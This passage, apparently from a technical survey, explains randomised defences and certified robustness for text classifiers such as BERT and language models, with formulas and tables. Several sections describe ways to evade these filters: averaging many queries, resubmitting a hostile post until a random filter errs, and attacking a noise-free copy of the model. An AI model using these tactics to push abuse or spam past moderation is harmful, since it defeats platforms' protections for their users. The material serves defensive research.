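Their theorem describes what the noise does to an attacker's importance scores. Let $I$ be the importance of a word without noise, the drop in score when the attacker deletes it. AdvFooler adds independent noise $v_1$ to the internal vector of the full text and $v_2$ to that of the text without the word, each component with mean zero and variance $\nu$. For small noise, the change in each score is roughly the noise multiplied by the gradient, the list of numbers showing how sensitive the score is to each component. With gradients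 $g$ and $\tilde{g}$, the attacker sees

$$I_{\text{new}} \approx I + g \cdot v_1 - \tilde{g} \cdot v_2$$

The noisy importance therefore follows a normal distribution with mean $I$ and variance

$$\nu\left(\lVert g \rVert^2 + \lVert \tilde{g} \rVert^2\right)$$

The published theorem leaves out the two squares, probably by mistake, but the conclusion is the same. More noise makes the attacker more likely to pick the wrong words. In one example from AG's News, the most important word was "Airlines" without noise and "Yesterday" with it.

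The theorem also shows how to defeat the defence. The mean of the noisy score is still the true importance, so an attacker can estimate it by averaging $k$ answers, which divides the variance by $k$. Hoang and colleagues acknowledge this limitation.

The experiments compared AdvFooler with SAFER and RanMASK, which classifies many copies of the text with random words hidden. The attacks could change up to 30% of the words in a news item and 10% in a film review, and could make up to 50 queries per word of the text. The table shows the results for BERT when attacked with TextFooler.

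| Defence | AG's News, clean | AG's News, attack | Queries | IMDB, clean | IMDB, attack | Queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 95.1% | 36.8% | 317 | 92.1% | 11.9% | 439 |
| SAFER | 94.4% | 46.7% | 333 | 92.1% | 50.5% | 1,262 |
| RanMASK | 90.1% | 54.6% | 512 | 92.6% | 35.8% | 2,392 |
| AdvFooler | 93.7% | 50.1% | 701 | 91.9% | 49.1% | 2,759 |

AdvFooler came second on both datasets and made the attacker send the most queries. It also worked well when combined with adversarial training. Adding it to InfoBERT, a version of BERT trained for robustness, raised accuracy on IMDB under TextFooler from 25.3% to 51.7%. Hoang and colleagues set the noise so that clean accuracy fell by at most one point, but they used the test set to choose it, which may have improved the results slightly.

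SAFER's accuracy on IMDB is 50.5% here, compared with 88.1% in the experiment by Wang and colleagues. Both experiments used the TextFooler attack, and the undefended models had nearly the same accuracy. Different limits on the attack or different settings for SAFER could explain the gap. A random defence's accuracy in one paper is therefore weak evidence of how it would compare with a defence tested in another.

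Hoang and colleagues also let the attacker use EOT, first with the usual query limit and then with ten times as many queries. The table shows BERT's accuracy under attack.

| Attack and test set | No defence | AdvFooler, single answers | AdvFooler, averaging, usual limit | AdvFooler, averaging, ten times the limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TextBugger, AG's News | 35.2% | 50.1% | 72.2% | 40.5% |
| TextFooler, AG's News | 36.8% | 50.1% | 70.2% | 41.0% |
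| TextBugger, IMDB | 9.2% | 42.4% | 59.5% | 38.6% |
| TextFooler, IMDB | 11.9% | 49.1% | 59.7% | 41.2% |

With the usual limit, averaging made the attack much weaker, because it ran out of queries before it had changed enough words. With ten times as many, it removed about two thirds of the protection on AG's News. Most of the protection on IMDB remained, although an attacker who could average still more answers might reduce it further. (In the last row, 49.1% comes from the main experiment. The published table of averaging results has 40.7%, which is the figure for BERT-Attack and probably a copying error.)

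Hoang and colleagues conclude that EOT is of limited practical use against AdvFooler. That is reasonable for an attacker who has to query a platform, because the higher limit allows 500 queries per word, or 100,000 for a 200-word review, and platforms probably let people post only 10 to 100 times a day. An attacker who can run a copy of the same model doesn't face this posting limit.

An attacker who has the model's weights can even switch the noise off. Hoang and colleagues tested this with HotFlip, a white-box attack that uses the model's gradients. On AG's News, the undefended model kept 37.7% accuracy under attack. AdvFooler kept 60.8% when HotFlip was run on the noisy model, but only 48.3% when the adversarial texts were generated on the model without noise.

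### Sending the same text again

Averaging helps an attacker find a better text. It is often enough to keep sending the one already at hand. If a random defence labels an altered text correctly with probability $p$ each time, independently of earlier answers, the chance of at least one mistake in $N$ tries is

$$1 - p^N$$

Suppose a hostile post slips past a filter 10% of the time. If it is submitted 20 times unchanged, it gets through at least once with probability $1 - 0.9^{20}$, or 88%. Seven tries give slightly better than even odds. Someone who may post 20 times a day could therefore probably publish it within a day.

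Lucas, Jagielski and colleagues (2023), in *Randomness in ML Defenses Helps Persistent Attackers and Hinders Evaluators*, call this the "Nag Factor", after children who repeat a request until their parents give in. A system without randomness always gives the same answer to the same request, so repeating it achieves nothing. Lucas and colleagues compared ordinary randomised smoothing, which uses fresh noise each time, with a version that uses the same noise for every input. When an attacker could try repeatedly, the version with fresh noise was less accurate, even when each answer was a vote over 100 noisy copies. All their experiments used small photographs from CIFAR-10, but the formula applies equally to text.

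Voting helps a great deal if mistakes are rare. If each altered copy is misclassified 10% of the time, independently of the others, a majority vote of 25 copies is wrong about once in six million votes. But if each copy is misclassified 40% of the time, the vote is wrong about 15% of the time, and an attacker who submits the same text 20 times has about a 96% chance of succeeding at least once. An attacker who can find a text near the decision boundary therefore still gains from submitting it repeatedly.

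The measured success of an attack depends heavily on whether a test counts one mistake or requires several. Hoang and colleagues ran an attack that uses only labels against AdvFooler, sent each resulting text to the system five more times, and took the most frequent answer as the result. By this measure, AdvFooler raised accuracy from 58.3% to between 78.8% and 85.7%, depending on the amount of noise. A text that misleads the system 40% of the time would count as a failed attack in about two thirds of such tests. But a person posting abuse needs only one wrong answer, and at least one of the five would be wrong 92% of the time.

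A platform could store its answer to each text and return that answer if the same text is submitted again, but an attacker could get a new random draw just by adding a comma or a space. Limiting the number of similar posts from one account would be more effective, though an attacker could get around the limit by opening more accounts.

### Whether the randomness itself protects

Fixing the random choices would stop an attacker from gaining by repetition. Lucas and colleagues also tested how much protection this removes by attacking three random image defences and a fixed version of each. With randomised smoothing, the two versions were about equally accurate under attack once each answer combined at least five noisy copies. They conclude that the protection comes from combining the answers for several images near the original and has little to do with unpredictability.

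The result for DiffPure, another of the three defences, is less clear. DiffPure adds noise to an image, then uses a generative model to remove the noise together with the attacker's changes. Its accuracy was 88% with fresh noise each time, 83% when it alternated between two noise patterns and 67% with only one. Three patterns were enough to match fresh noise, so the randomness did contribute, but very little of it was needed.

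*Demystifying Adversarial Robustness in Diffusion Models* (2025) suggests a reason. EOT finds changes that work well on average, but the defence uses one particular draw of noise. The directions EOT found had a correlation of only 0.17 with the best directions for the actual draw. Attackers would probably do much better if they could predict the draw, so a fixed defence has to keep its random numbers secret.

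Gao and colleagues object more generally that the defence should weaken as the classifier becomes less sensitive to the random changes. To preserve clean accuracy, a defender wants the classifier to give the same answer whatever change the text undergoes. But a classifier that ignored every change would behave exactly as if there were none.

They prove this for a simple case, where each input is a single number. Positive inputs follow a normal distribution around 1 and negative ones around −1, both with a standard deviation of 1. The classifier labels any number above zero positive. The table gives the results of their formulas for an attacker who can move the number by 0.5 and a defence that adds random numbers with mean 1 and standard deviation 1.

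| Stage | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under attack | Correct answers that survive the attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 84.1% | 69.1% | 82.2% |
| Random numbers added | 71.1% | 60.9% | 85.7% |
| Classifier retrained on the changed inputs | 76.0% | 63.8% | 83.9% |
| Vote over very many copies | 84.1% | 69.1% | 82.2% |

The last column shows Gao and colleagues' measure of robustness. It improves when the defence adds random numbers, but only because the defence itself causes so many mistakes. The system becomes less accurate on every kind of input. Retraining and voting recover the lost accuracy and remove the apparent gain in robustness.

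Their experiments support the argument, but they also use only images. BaRT, a defence that applies several random transformations to a picture, gave some protection to a classifier that had not been trained on transformed pictures. After the classifier was retrained on them, its clean accuracy rose above 90%, but the attack's success rate approached 100%.

On text, the results of Wang and colleagues fit this pattern for random adverbs. Training BERT on sentences with inserted adverbs raised clean accuracy from 89.5% to 91.5%, but average accuracy under attack fell from 67.8% to 56.0%. But the same kind of training with random synonyms raised both clean accuracy, from 90.5% to 91.8%, and average accuracy under attack, from 71.9% to 73.1%.

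The difference may be that a random synonym can replace a word the attacker altered, while inserting an adverb leaves all the attacker's words in place, much as adding a random number leaves the attacker's shift of 0.5 in place. Replacing words with synonyms may therefore undo part of the attack even if the classifier is fully adapted to synonyms. The simple model leaves this out, so its conclusion that voting removes all protection does not apply to defences such as RS&V, which replaces most of the words in a review.

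In *Can stochastic pre-processing defenses protect your models?*, Gao, Shumailov and colleagues (2022) agree that random changes make black-box attacks harder, especially for attackers with few queries. They found no evidence that such changes help against an attacker who has the model's weights. In their longer paper, they add that even an attacker without the weights may be able to work out which random changes a system makes and then average over them on a private computer. The defender could keep altering the set of possible changes to prevent this. Random synonyms remain a useful obstacle to attackers if the platform does so, limits queries and keeps its model private.

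## Random changes with a mathematical guarantee

Accuracy measured under attack holds only for the attacks tested, and a better attack may lower it. Randomised smoothing can give each text a certified radius, which is a number of edits up to which no attack can change the label, even if the attacker has the model's weights and unlimited queries. A system's certified accuracy is the share of texts that it labels correctly and whose label no attack of a stated kind and size can change, so it is a lower limit on accuracy under any such attack.

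### Copies that two texts have in common

Write $f$ for an ordinary classifier and $\phi(x)$ for a randomly altered copy of the text $x$. The smoothed classifier $g$ returns the label that $f$ gives most often to such copies:

$$p_c(x) = \Pr[f(\phi(x)) = c], \qquad g(x) = \arg\max_c \, p_c(x)$$

Here $p_c(x)$ is the share of votes for label $c$ over all possible copies, each weighted by its probability.

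Suppose an attacker replaces "clever" with "crafty" in the review "A charming film with a clever script and a moving finale". The system deletes each word with a probability of 0.9, and the same deletions are applied to the original and the altered version. In 90% of the draws, the replaced word is deleted and the two copies become identical, so the classifier gives them the same label, however badly it judges "crafty". At most 10% of the votes can therefore differ between the two versions.

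This argument depends only on how often the two texts produce the same copies, not on how the classifier works, so it applies to BERT as well as to a model that the defender can only query.

### The guarantee for random deletion

Suppose the system deletes each word with probability $p$, the top label has a share of at least $m$, and an attacker replaces $r$ words. All $r$ positions disappear with probability $p^r$, and the two copies then agree. In the worst case, every other draw changes from the right label to the wrong one. The share of the top label in the altered text $x'$ is therefore at least

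$$p_c(x') \geq m - (1 - p^r)$$

With two labels, the original label wins as long as this is more than a half. For $p = 0.9$ and $m = 0.99$, the worst case is:

| Words replaced | Draws with identical copies | Lowest possible share of the top label |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90.0% | 89.0% |
| 3 | 72.9% | 71.9% |
| 5 | 59.0% | 58.0% |
| 6 | 53.1% | 52.1% |
| 7 | 47.8% | 46.8% |

The label is thus safe for six edits. With seven the proof fails, although the label may well survive an actual attack.

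Inserted and deleted words need a slightly different argument, because the two texts no longer have the same length. If the attacker inserts $r$ words, the system removes all of them with probability $p^r$, and what remains is an ordinary random copy of the original. The top label's share is then at least $p^r m$, which again allows six edits. If the attacker deletes $r$ words, the same reasoning runs the other way and gives at least

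$$\frac{m - (1 - p^r)}{p^r}$$

This stays above one half for up to 37 deletions. Deleting words has little effect because the system already removes nine words in ten, so the classifier would rarely have seen the deleted ones.

Huang, Marchant and colleagues (2024), in *CERT-ED*, prove a bound for any mixture of insertions, deletions and replacements. Write $\mu_1$ for a lower limit on the top label's share and $\mu_2$ for an upper limit on the runner-up's. The certified radius is

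$$r = \left\lfloor \log_p \frac{2 + \mu_2 - \mu_1}{2} \right\rfloor$$

where the brackets mean rounding down. With two labels, $\mu_2$ is $1 - \mu_1$ and the fraction becomes $1.5 - m$. For $m = 0.99$ this is 0.51, and $\log_{0.9} 0.51$ is about 6.4, so the formula also gives six edits.

The general form works for more than two labels because the top label can lose at most $1 - p^r$ and the runner-up can gain at most the same amount. Suppose the top topic of a news item has 90% of the votes and the runner-up has at most 6%. The formula then gives a radius of five edits. Without the runner-up's figure, the defender would have to assume that a single other topic holds the remaining 10%, and the radius would be four.

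The deletion rate also sets a ceiling. Even if every copy receives the same label, $p^r$ must stay above a half. Huang and colleagues tested three rates:

| Deletion rate | Highest possible radius | Words left of a 231-word review | Words left of a 20-word sentence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 3 | 46 | 4 |
| 90% | 6 | 23 | 2 |
| 95% | 13 | 12 | 1 |

A larger radius therefore requires a classifier that can label a text from very few words. This is feasible for a long review that repeats the same opinion, but two random words from a single sentence usually contain no opinion.

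### Estimating the votes from a sample

A 200-word review has $2^{200}$ possible sets of deletions, so nobody can compute the exact share $m$ of copies that get the top label. The system instead classifies a random sample of copies and calculates a cautious lower limit for $m$. The usual method, Clopper-Pearson, takes the smallest share that is still compatible with the sample. If $k$ of $n$ sampled copies got the top label, this limit is the value of $m$ at which a result of $k$ or more would occur only 5% of the time. When all $n$ copies agree, the limit is $0.05^{1/n}$.

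| Copies, all with the same label | Lower limit on the share | Certified radius at 90% deletion |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.741 | 2 |
| 25 | 0.887 | 4 |
| 100 | 0.970 | 6 |
| 4,000 | 0.999 | 6 |

If only 95% of the copies agree, a sample of 100 gives a limit of about 0.90 and a radius of four, while a sample of 4,000 gives 0.944 and a radius of five. Large samples therefore matter most for texts where the vote is not unanimous.

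Huang and colleagues use 1,000 copies to choose the label and another 4,000 to estimate the shares. They need separate samples because the leading label's share tends to be too high in the sample used to choose it. If the leading label differs between the two samples, the system reports a radius of zero.

The confidence level applies to each text separately. With a level of 95%, the estimated limit may be too high for up to one text in 20. An attacker may still be unable to flip those labels, because the proof assumes the worst possible classifier. When the vote is clear, a stricter level lowers the limit only slightly. With 4,000 unanimous copies, an error rate of one in 1,000 instead of one in 20 lowers it from 0.999 to 0.998.

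The theorem's guarantee also applies only to a vote over all possible copies, while a running platform votes over a sample. In the example with $m = 0.99$, six edits could push the true share down to 52.1%, and a vote over 1,000 copies would then be wrong about 9% of the time. An attacker could exploit this by submitting the same text repeatedly, as Lucas and colleagues describe for images. The platform could prevent this by using a larger sample or declining to answer when the vote is close.

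### Random synonyms with known overlap

*SAFER* (Ye, Gong and Liu, 2020) applies the same idea to synonym replacement. The attacker can replace each word only with synonyms from a fixed table. SAFER replaces every word with a random choice from a longer list of related words, which has up to 100 entries by default and can include the original word. Training uses texts altered in the same way.

Here an attacked word need not disappear for two copies to agree. If "clever" and "smart" have lists of 100 words each and share 95 of them, the two texts can draw the same word 95% of the time. Write $q_i$ for the smallest overlap between the list of the $i$-th word and that of any of its synonyms. If the attacker replaces a set $A$ of words, no label's share can move by more than

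$$1 - \prod_{i \in A} q_i$$

If an attacker replaces three words, each with an overlap of 0.95, the label's share can shift by at most 14.3 percentage points. In a two-class task, the label is then safe if its share is above 64.3%. To certify a text, SAFER assumes that the attacker picks the words with the smallest overlaps.

In the experiments, Ye and colleagues let the attacker replace every word of a review at once. If each word had an overlap of 0.95, the product for a 200-word text would be close to zero, but the way SAFER builds its lists can keep the overlap at 1. It follows chains of synonyms, from a word to its synonyms, then to theirs. If the chain reaches fewer than 100 words, the list contains all of them, and every word in the group has the same list. Replacing one word in the group with another then doesn't change the distribution of the random copies, so the overlap is 1. Words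 without synonyms don't lower the product either.

The length of the lists controls the balance between clean and certified accuracy. The results are for a convolutional network on IMDB.

| Longest list | Clean accuracy | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 20 words | 88.5% | 65.6% |
| 50 words | 88.5% | 77.3% |
| 100 words | 88.1% | 81.2% |
| 250 words | 84.8% | 80.0% |
| 1,000 words | 67.5% | 65.1% |

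Longer lists increase the overlap, so the gap between the two columns shrinks from 23 points to about two. But a list of 1,000 words presumably includes many only distantly related to the original word, and the classifier then fails on ordinary reviews too.

With BERT, SAFER reached a certified accuracy of 87.35% on IMDB. In the same study, plain BERT had a clean accuracy of 91%, which fell to 20.1% under TextFooler. Two earlier methods were unsuitable for BERT because they traced the range of possible values through each layer of the network. They certified about 79% with a convolutional network. High certified accuracy on one set of reviews is evidently a poor guide to accuracy on another, since on a set of Amazon reviews SAFER certified only 24.9% with a convolutional network, compared with 14.0% for the better of the two earlier methods.

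### Masking words or deleting them

RanMASK hides a random selection of words behind a mask symbol instead of removing them. Its guarantee covers replacement by any word at all, not just by listed synonyms. If a text has $n$ words, the system leaves $s$ of them visible and the attacker has replaced $d$, then none of the replaced words is visible with probability

$$\binom{n-d}{s} \Big/ \binom{n}{s}$$

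When 20 words of a 200-word review are visible and six words have been replaced, the chance that none of the replacements is visible is 52.7%. The chance under random deletion is almost the same, at $0.9^6$, or 53.1%, so the two methods tolerate about the same number of replacements.

Masking and random deletion differ when the attacker inserts a word. Masking preserves the length of the text, so a masked copy of the longer version never matches a masked copy of the original. RanMASK's guarantee therefore doesn't hold if even one word is inserted, while the guarantee for random deletion covers insertions. This matters in practice because attacks such as BAE also insert words.

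Huang and colleagues compared CERT-ED and RanMASK using RoBERTa as the classifier. On the full IMDB test set, clean accuracy was 93.5% without smoothing, 86.9% with RanMASK and 88.3% with CERT-ED. Both smoothed systems altered 90% of the words and had a median radius of two. For two labels and this deletion rate, a radius of two means the lower limit on the top label's share was between 69% and 77%.

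Other tasks allowed larger radii. CERT-ED's median radius was six on both spam emails and unreliable news, the maximum possible with 90% deletion. On satirical news it reached eight with 95% deletion. Huang and colleagues point out that a single adjective may determine the sentiment of a text, whereas signs of fake news tend to be spread over the whole article.

The radii of the two methods are not directly comparable, because RanMASK's radius counts only replacements. Huang and colleagues therefore also counted the texts inside each guarantee. On IMDB, the median was about $10^{14}$ for RanMASK and three times as many for CERT-ED. The count allows any of 50,265 vocabulary items in any position, so most of these texts are presumably nonsense. It therefore does not measure how many plausible attacks each guarantee stops.

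They also attacked each system directly, using 1,000 IMDB reviews and votes over 100 copies. BAE-I is the version of BAE that inserts words, and Clare inserts, replaces and merges words using suggestions from a language model.

| Attack on IMDB | No defence | RanMASK | CERT-ED |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 94.8% | 86.9% | 87.9% |
| TextFooler | 8.0% | 53.0% | 54.0% |
| BERT-Attack | 9.2% | 52.4% | 55.3% |
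| DeepWordBug | 30.0% | 45.9% | 49.9% |
| BAE-I | 28.1% | 81.9% | 71.1% |
| Clare | 50.3% | 85.5% | 82.3% |

This targeted evaluation shows that a defence can resist attacks well beyond its guarantee. In the original tests, TextFooler changed about 13 words in an average IMDB review, far more than a median radius of two. CERT-ED still labelled more than half of the reviews correctly under that attack. The guarantee doesn't cover these additional successes, so a better attack might remove them.

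RanMASK did better than CERT-ED against both attacks that insert words, although its guarantee doesn't cover insertions. Huang and colleagues attribute this to the test's time limit, under which they stopped any attack still running after ten minutes and counted it as a failure. CERT-ED runs about three times as fast as RanMASK, probably because deletion makes the copies shorter, so an attacker could send it more queries in that time. On AG's News, Clare sent an average of 8,891 queries to CERT-ED and 4,253 to RanMASK. The time limit also makes both defences look stronger than they would against an attacker with more time.

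### Four kinds of edit in the space of word vectors

Zhang, Hong and colleagues (2023), in *Text-CRS*, add most of the randomness to the vectors that represent the words. They treat each attack as a change of word order combined with a change in the vectors, and choose a type of noise to suit it:

| Attack | Random change made by the defence |
|---|---|
| Replacing words with synonyms | Random synonyms, with closer ones more likely |
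| Reordering words | Random new order, all equally likely |
| Inserting words | Normally distributed random numbers added to the vectors |
| Deleting words | Each word's vector set to zero with a fixed probability |

The first choice responds to a weakness of SAFER, which draws distant and close relatives of a word equally often. For normally distributed noise there is a well-known formula from work on images. If the noise has standard deviation $\sigma$ and the two leading labels have shares $p_A$ and $p_B$, the label is safe for any change up to a distance of

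$$R = \frac{\sigma}{2}\left(\Phi^{-1}(p_A) - \Phi^{-1}(p_B)\right)$$

where $\Phi^{-1}$ is the inverse of the normal distribution function. With $\sigma = 1$ and shares of 99% and 1%, $R$ is about 2.3. This is a distance between vectors, so the number of words it covers depends on how far apart the vectors of the original and altered words lie.

Zhang and colleagues report an average certified accuracy of 81.7% across AG's News, Amazon and IMDB, using BERT and an older recurrent network. The average also covers five attacks and is not specific to sentiment analysis. Their method, Text-CRS, was the first to certify against all four kinds of edit, and its guarantee for insertions can also be used for the other three.

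Text-CRS's guarantees are narrower than the list suggests. Huang and colleagues left it out of their comparison because it certifies only some of the texts that are one edit away from the original. Its radius, measured in arbitrary word edits, is zero for any text longer than two words. The certified accuracies of 81.7% for Text-CRS and 87.35% for SAFER therefore refer to different guarantees, and the higher figure doesn't necessarily mean better protection.

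### Deleting more from longer texts

A fixed deletion rate suits texts of average length best. Removing 90% of a 500-word review leaves 50 words, more than the classifier probably needs, while a 20-word review is left with two. In Huang, Ohrimenko and colleagues (2025), in *AdaptDel*, the four researchers behind CERT-ED let the rate depend on the length $|x|$ of the text:

$$\psi(x) = \max\left(p_{\min},\; 1 - \frac{k}{|x|}\right)$$

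Yelp reviews average 134 words, so a minimum deletion rate of 90% gives $k = 13$. Every longer review keeps about 13 words on average. The system therefore deletes 95.1% of a 268-word review and 97.4% of a 500-word one, which raises the maximum number of replaced words that the guarantee can cover from six at a 90% rate to 13 and 26, respectively. The minimum rate prevents a radius of zero on short texts. Without it, the system would delete only 35% of a 20-word review, and no guarantee is possible below 50%.

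The proof is complicated because the deletion rate depends on the length of the text. An attacker who inserts a word changes the rate, which slightly changes the probabilities of even the copies that omit the new word. Huang and colleagues find the worst case by assuming that the top label depends on the copies whose probabilities shrink the most. For each radius in turn, their program considers every combination of insertions, deletions and replacements with that total. It computes how low the top label's share could fall and how high the runner-up's could rise, and stops when the two meet.

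A second version, AdaptDel+, groups texts by length and searches for the best number of remaining words in each group. For Yelp, the search uses 200 training reviews per group and selects the number that gives the largest radius at which at least 40% of them are still certified. The classifier trains on copies with deletion rates between 70% and 99%.

The Yelp comparison used 10,000 reviews with five levels of sentiment. Each system classified 1,000 copies to choose a label and 4,000 to certify it. Wrongly labelled reviews count as having a radius of zero, so the last column gives the average for correctly labelled reviews, which is the average radius divided by clean accuracy.

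| System | Clean accuracy | Average radius | Average radius, correct labels only |
|---|---|---|---|
| No smoothing | 69.3% | – | – |
| RanMASK | 57.2% | 0.61 | 1.07 |
| CERT-ED | 58.6% | 0.75 | 1.28 |
| AdaptDel | 57.0% | 0.99 | 1.74 |
| AdaptDel+ | 56.2% | 0.77 | 1.37 |

AdaptDel increased CERT-ED's average radius by about a third, mostly through gains on the longest quarter of the reviews. The average radius is still less than one word. Neighbouring levels of sentiment, such as four and five stars, are hard to distinguish using a dozen random words, so the votes are often close.

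Huang and colleagues report larger improvements across all four of their datasets, which also include IMDB, spam and unreliable news. The average radius grew by more than 50%, and the median number of texts inside the guarantee grew by up to 30 orders of magnitude. In the CERT-ED experiments, a radius of six on spam emails corresponded to about $10^{39}$ texts, or between six and seven orders of magnitude per edit. At that rate, 30 orders of magnitude add only about five words to the radius. On Yelp, the median number of texts fell slightly, from $10^{7.2}$ for CERT-ED to $10^{6.9}$ for AdaptDel.

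AdaptDel classifies each text 5,000 times, as CERT-ED does. It probably takes no longer than CERT-ED, because its copies of long texts are shorter and computing the bounds takes little work compared with running the classifier.

### Certifying a language model through its answers

Deletion works best if the classifier has trained on texts with missing words, which the user of a commercial language model usually can't arrange. Wang, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *CluCERT*, instead try to give the model readable copies. Their system works as follows:

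1. A language model ranks the words by importance, and the system keeps a fixed number of them.
2. The system masks random words in this shortened text and fills the gaps with synonyms from WordNet and similar sources. It makes 1,000 copies in this way.
3. It groups the copies by meaning, using their embeddings, and discards all but the largest group.
4. The language model classifies the remaining copies, and the majority label wins.
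5. The system computes a radius from the votes, counting replaced words only.

The tests used 2,000 texts from each dataset. The radii in the table are for GPT-3.5, an old model by 2026 standards. The other figures are apparently for Vicuna, a small open model. SelfDenoise is an earlier method in which a language model fills in the gaps.

| Method on SST-2 | Average radius | Clean accuracy | TextBugger success | DeepWordBug success |
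|---|---|---|---|---|
| RanMASK | 1.24 | 84.2% | 52.3% | 47.4% |
| SelfDenoise | 1.38 | 90.4% | 44.6% | 35.7% |
| CluCERT | 1.58 | 91.0% | 41.3% | 31.2% |

CluCERT had the best result in every column. Its average radius was already 1.51 without the grouping step, so most of the increase over SelfDenoise came from other steps. Wang and colleagues also report that CluCERT was about 6.8 times as fast as SelfDenoise at making 1,000 copies of a text, mainly because it looks up synonyms instead of generating them with a language model. It still sends up to 1,000 copies to the model for classification. Under TextBugger, a success rate of 41.3% would leave an accuracy of about 53%.

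However, Wang and colleagues compute the radii for the shortened text, not the text the user submitted, so the radii are not guarantees in the same sense as CERT-ED's. An attacker who changes one word of the original may alter the ranking in step 1, so that the system keeps several different words. A radius of one for the shortened text therefore doesn't prove that the original can withstand a single edit.

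The formula also contains a factor $\gamma$ for how often a copy's label changes when an altered word remains visible. A strict guarantee would use the worst case, $\gamma = 1$. The paper instead sets $\gamma$ equal to the top label's overall share of the votes, assuming that it doesn't matter which words remain visible. This assumption is doubtful for sentiment, because a copy that still contains "charming" is more likely to be judged positive than one that doesn't, and "charming" is the sort of word an attacker would change. If the top label has 70% of the votes and a tenth of the words in a long text remain visible, the strict formula for two labels allows two edits and the approximation allows three.

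Two further objections apply to the proof, and the paper doesn't discuss them. First, the proof assumes that masking an altered word removes every trace of it. But suppose an attacker has replaced "clever" with "crafty". If the system fills the gap with a synonym of the masked word, "clever" may become "smart" while "crafty" becomes "sly", and the copies still differ. SAFER accounts for this by measuring how much the two words' synonym lists overlap. Second, the proof doesn't cover step 3, in which the system discards some copies. The same copy may belong to the largest group for the original text but not for the altered one. The average radius of 1.58 is therefore better read as an estimate of robustness than as a proven limit.

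### Attacks outside the guarantee

Each guarantee covers only the edits that its proof allows. SAFER certified 87.35% of IMDB reviews with BERT, but Hoang and colleagues measured only 50.5% accuracy for it under TextFooler. These results don't necessarily conflict, because TextFooler can use replacements that are missing from SAFER's table. It accepts words with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7, while the table contains only synonyms with a similarity of at least 0.8. SAFER's settings may also have differed. The table also omits misspellings such as "cleverr". Ye and colleagues suggest that simply adding an "unknown word" entry to every list of synonyms would cover unlisted words, but they did not test this.

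Random deletion covers misspellings and unlisted words because it makes no assumption about what the attacker writes. A misspelt word counts as one edit. However, the guarantee holds only for a small number of edits, at most 13 even at a deletion rate of 95%. An attacker who replaces almost every word exceeds this limit, as does a full paraphrase such as the politely reworded spam of Sultana and colleagues.

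The opposite problem is that a few edits can change the true label. "A charming film with a clever script and a moving finale" needs only three replacements to become "A tedious film with a stupid script and a dreadful finale". A system with a certified radius of three on the first sentence would have to classify the second as positive too. For short opinions, a large radius would therefore suggest that the classifier ignores the words that matter. The low radii on sentiment data are due partly to weaknesses in the methods and partly to how few edits it takes to reverse an opinion.

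SAFER avoids most of this conflict by allowing only near-synonyms, which is also why it can let the attacker replace every word. But a synonym table doesn't account for which sense of a word a sentence uses, and several small shifts in meaning can add up. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that the number of edits is only a stand-in for similarity of meaning. No method described here certifies that a label will stay the same under every rewording with the same meaning, since that would require a mathematical definition of meaning.

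In *Certified Robustness under Heterogeneous Perturbations via Hybrid Randomized Smoothing*, Delattre, Wu and colleagues (2026) prove that separate guarantees for a post's caption and picture do not guarantee the decision on the whole post. If the caption is certified for two edits and the picture for a certain amount of noise, an attacker can stay within both limits and still change the decision, because each small change reduces the same majority. They derive a joint guarantee and test it on safety filters, but not on sentiment analysis. The tests include memes whose picture and text are each harmless but offensive together.

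## What random changes cost in accuracy and computing time

Defending with random changes to the input alters ordinary texts as well as attacked ones, and on most platforms nearly all texts are ordinary. The classifier therefore mislabels some ordinary texts that it would otherwise have labelled correctly. The platform also usually has to run the classifier on several copies of each text instead of one.

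### How a random edit loses the opinion

A random edit can delete the word that expresses the opinion, separate "not" from the word it negates, or remove the emoji that shows a remark was sarcastic. Even swapping in a close synonym can cause a misjudgement. In their work on CluCERT, Wang and colleagues give the example of a sentence that calls an airline's response to delayed flights "thoughtful". Replacing this word with "polite" can make a language model misjudge the sentence. They present the change as an attack, but a defence that picks synonyms at random could cause the same error in an honest customer's post.

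Short posts are the most vulnerable. Take the invented post "Phone arrived today and the camera is not great 🙄", which has ten tokens if the emoji counts as one. Suppose the system deletes each token with a probability of 0.9, a common rate in methods with a guarantee. The copies then look like this:

| What remains of the opinion | Share of copies |
|---|---|
| The emoji, "not great" or both | 10.9% |
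| "great" without "not" or the emoji | 8.1% |
| "not" without "great" or the emoji | 8.1% |
| None of the three | 72.9% |

Only about one copy in nine clearly supports the right label. The vote depends mostly on how the classifier labels fragments such as "phone the", and more copies would not help.

A 200-word review might have 16 favourable words and four unfavourable ones. At the same deletion rate, a copy keeps two of these 20 on average. Favourable words outnumber unfavourable ones in 69% of the copies, and the reverse is true in 8%. The remaining 23% have equal numbers of each, or none. Even if the classifier labels all of those as negative, the vote is still positive. In real reviews, some words matter more than others, but a long text can usually lose a negation or a key adjective without losing its overall opinion.

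Deleting fewer words would protect the short post's ordinary label. At a deletion rate of 25%, the emoji or "not great" remains in 89% of the copies. But no guarantee is possible at deletion rates below 50%, so the post would lose its certified radius.

### Text length and the kind of evidence

In tests by Wang and colleagues, SAFER, which takes a vote over copies of a text with random synonyms, reduced clean accuracy less on long texts, as expected. The loss was 7.2 points on MR, whose sentences average 20 words, and 1.1 points on IMDB, whose reviews average 215. But the loss was only 1.8 points on SST-2, whose texts also average 20 words. The SST-2 classifier was trained on about 67,000 texts, many of them phrases cut from sentences, while the MR classifier was trained on 9,000. The additional training data may have made the SST-2 classifier less sensitive to unusual synonyms.

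The effect of deletion also depends on the task. It differs greatly between IMDB reviews and the spam emails used to test AdaptDel, although the two are almost equally long. The table shows the clean accuracy that Huang and colleagues measured at several minimum deletion rates. AdaptDel deletes more than the minimum share from long texts.

| Minimum deletion rate | Yelp, five levels (134 words) | IMDB (231 words) | Spam emails (228 words) |
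|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 69.3% | 93.5% | 98.0% |
| 50% | 67.9% | 94.6% | 98.2% |
| 70% | 65.3% | 91.3% | 98.0% |
| 90% | 57.0% | 88.0% | 97.7% |
| 95% | 48.4% | 85.3% | 97.7% |

At the highest rate, a film review or email of average length keeps about 11 words. Accuracy fell by 8.2 points on film reviews but only 0.3 on spam, presumably because almost any part of a spam email is enough to identify it. It fell by nearly 21 points on Yelp, which has shorter reviews and five levels of sentiment.

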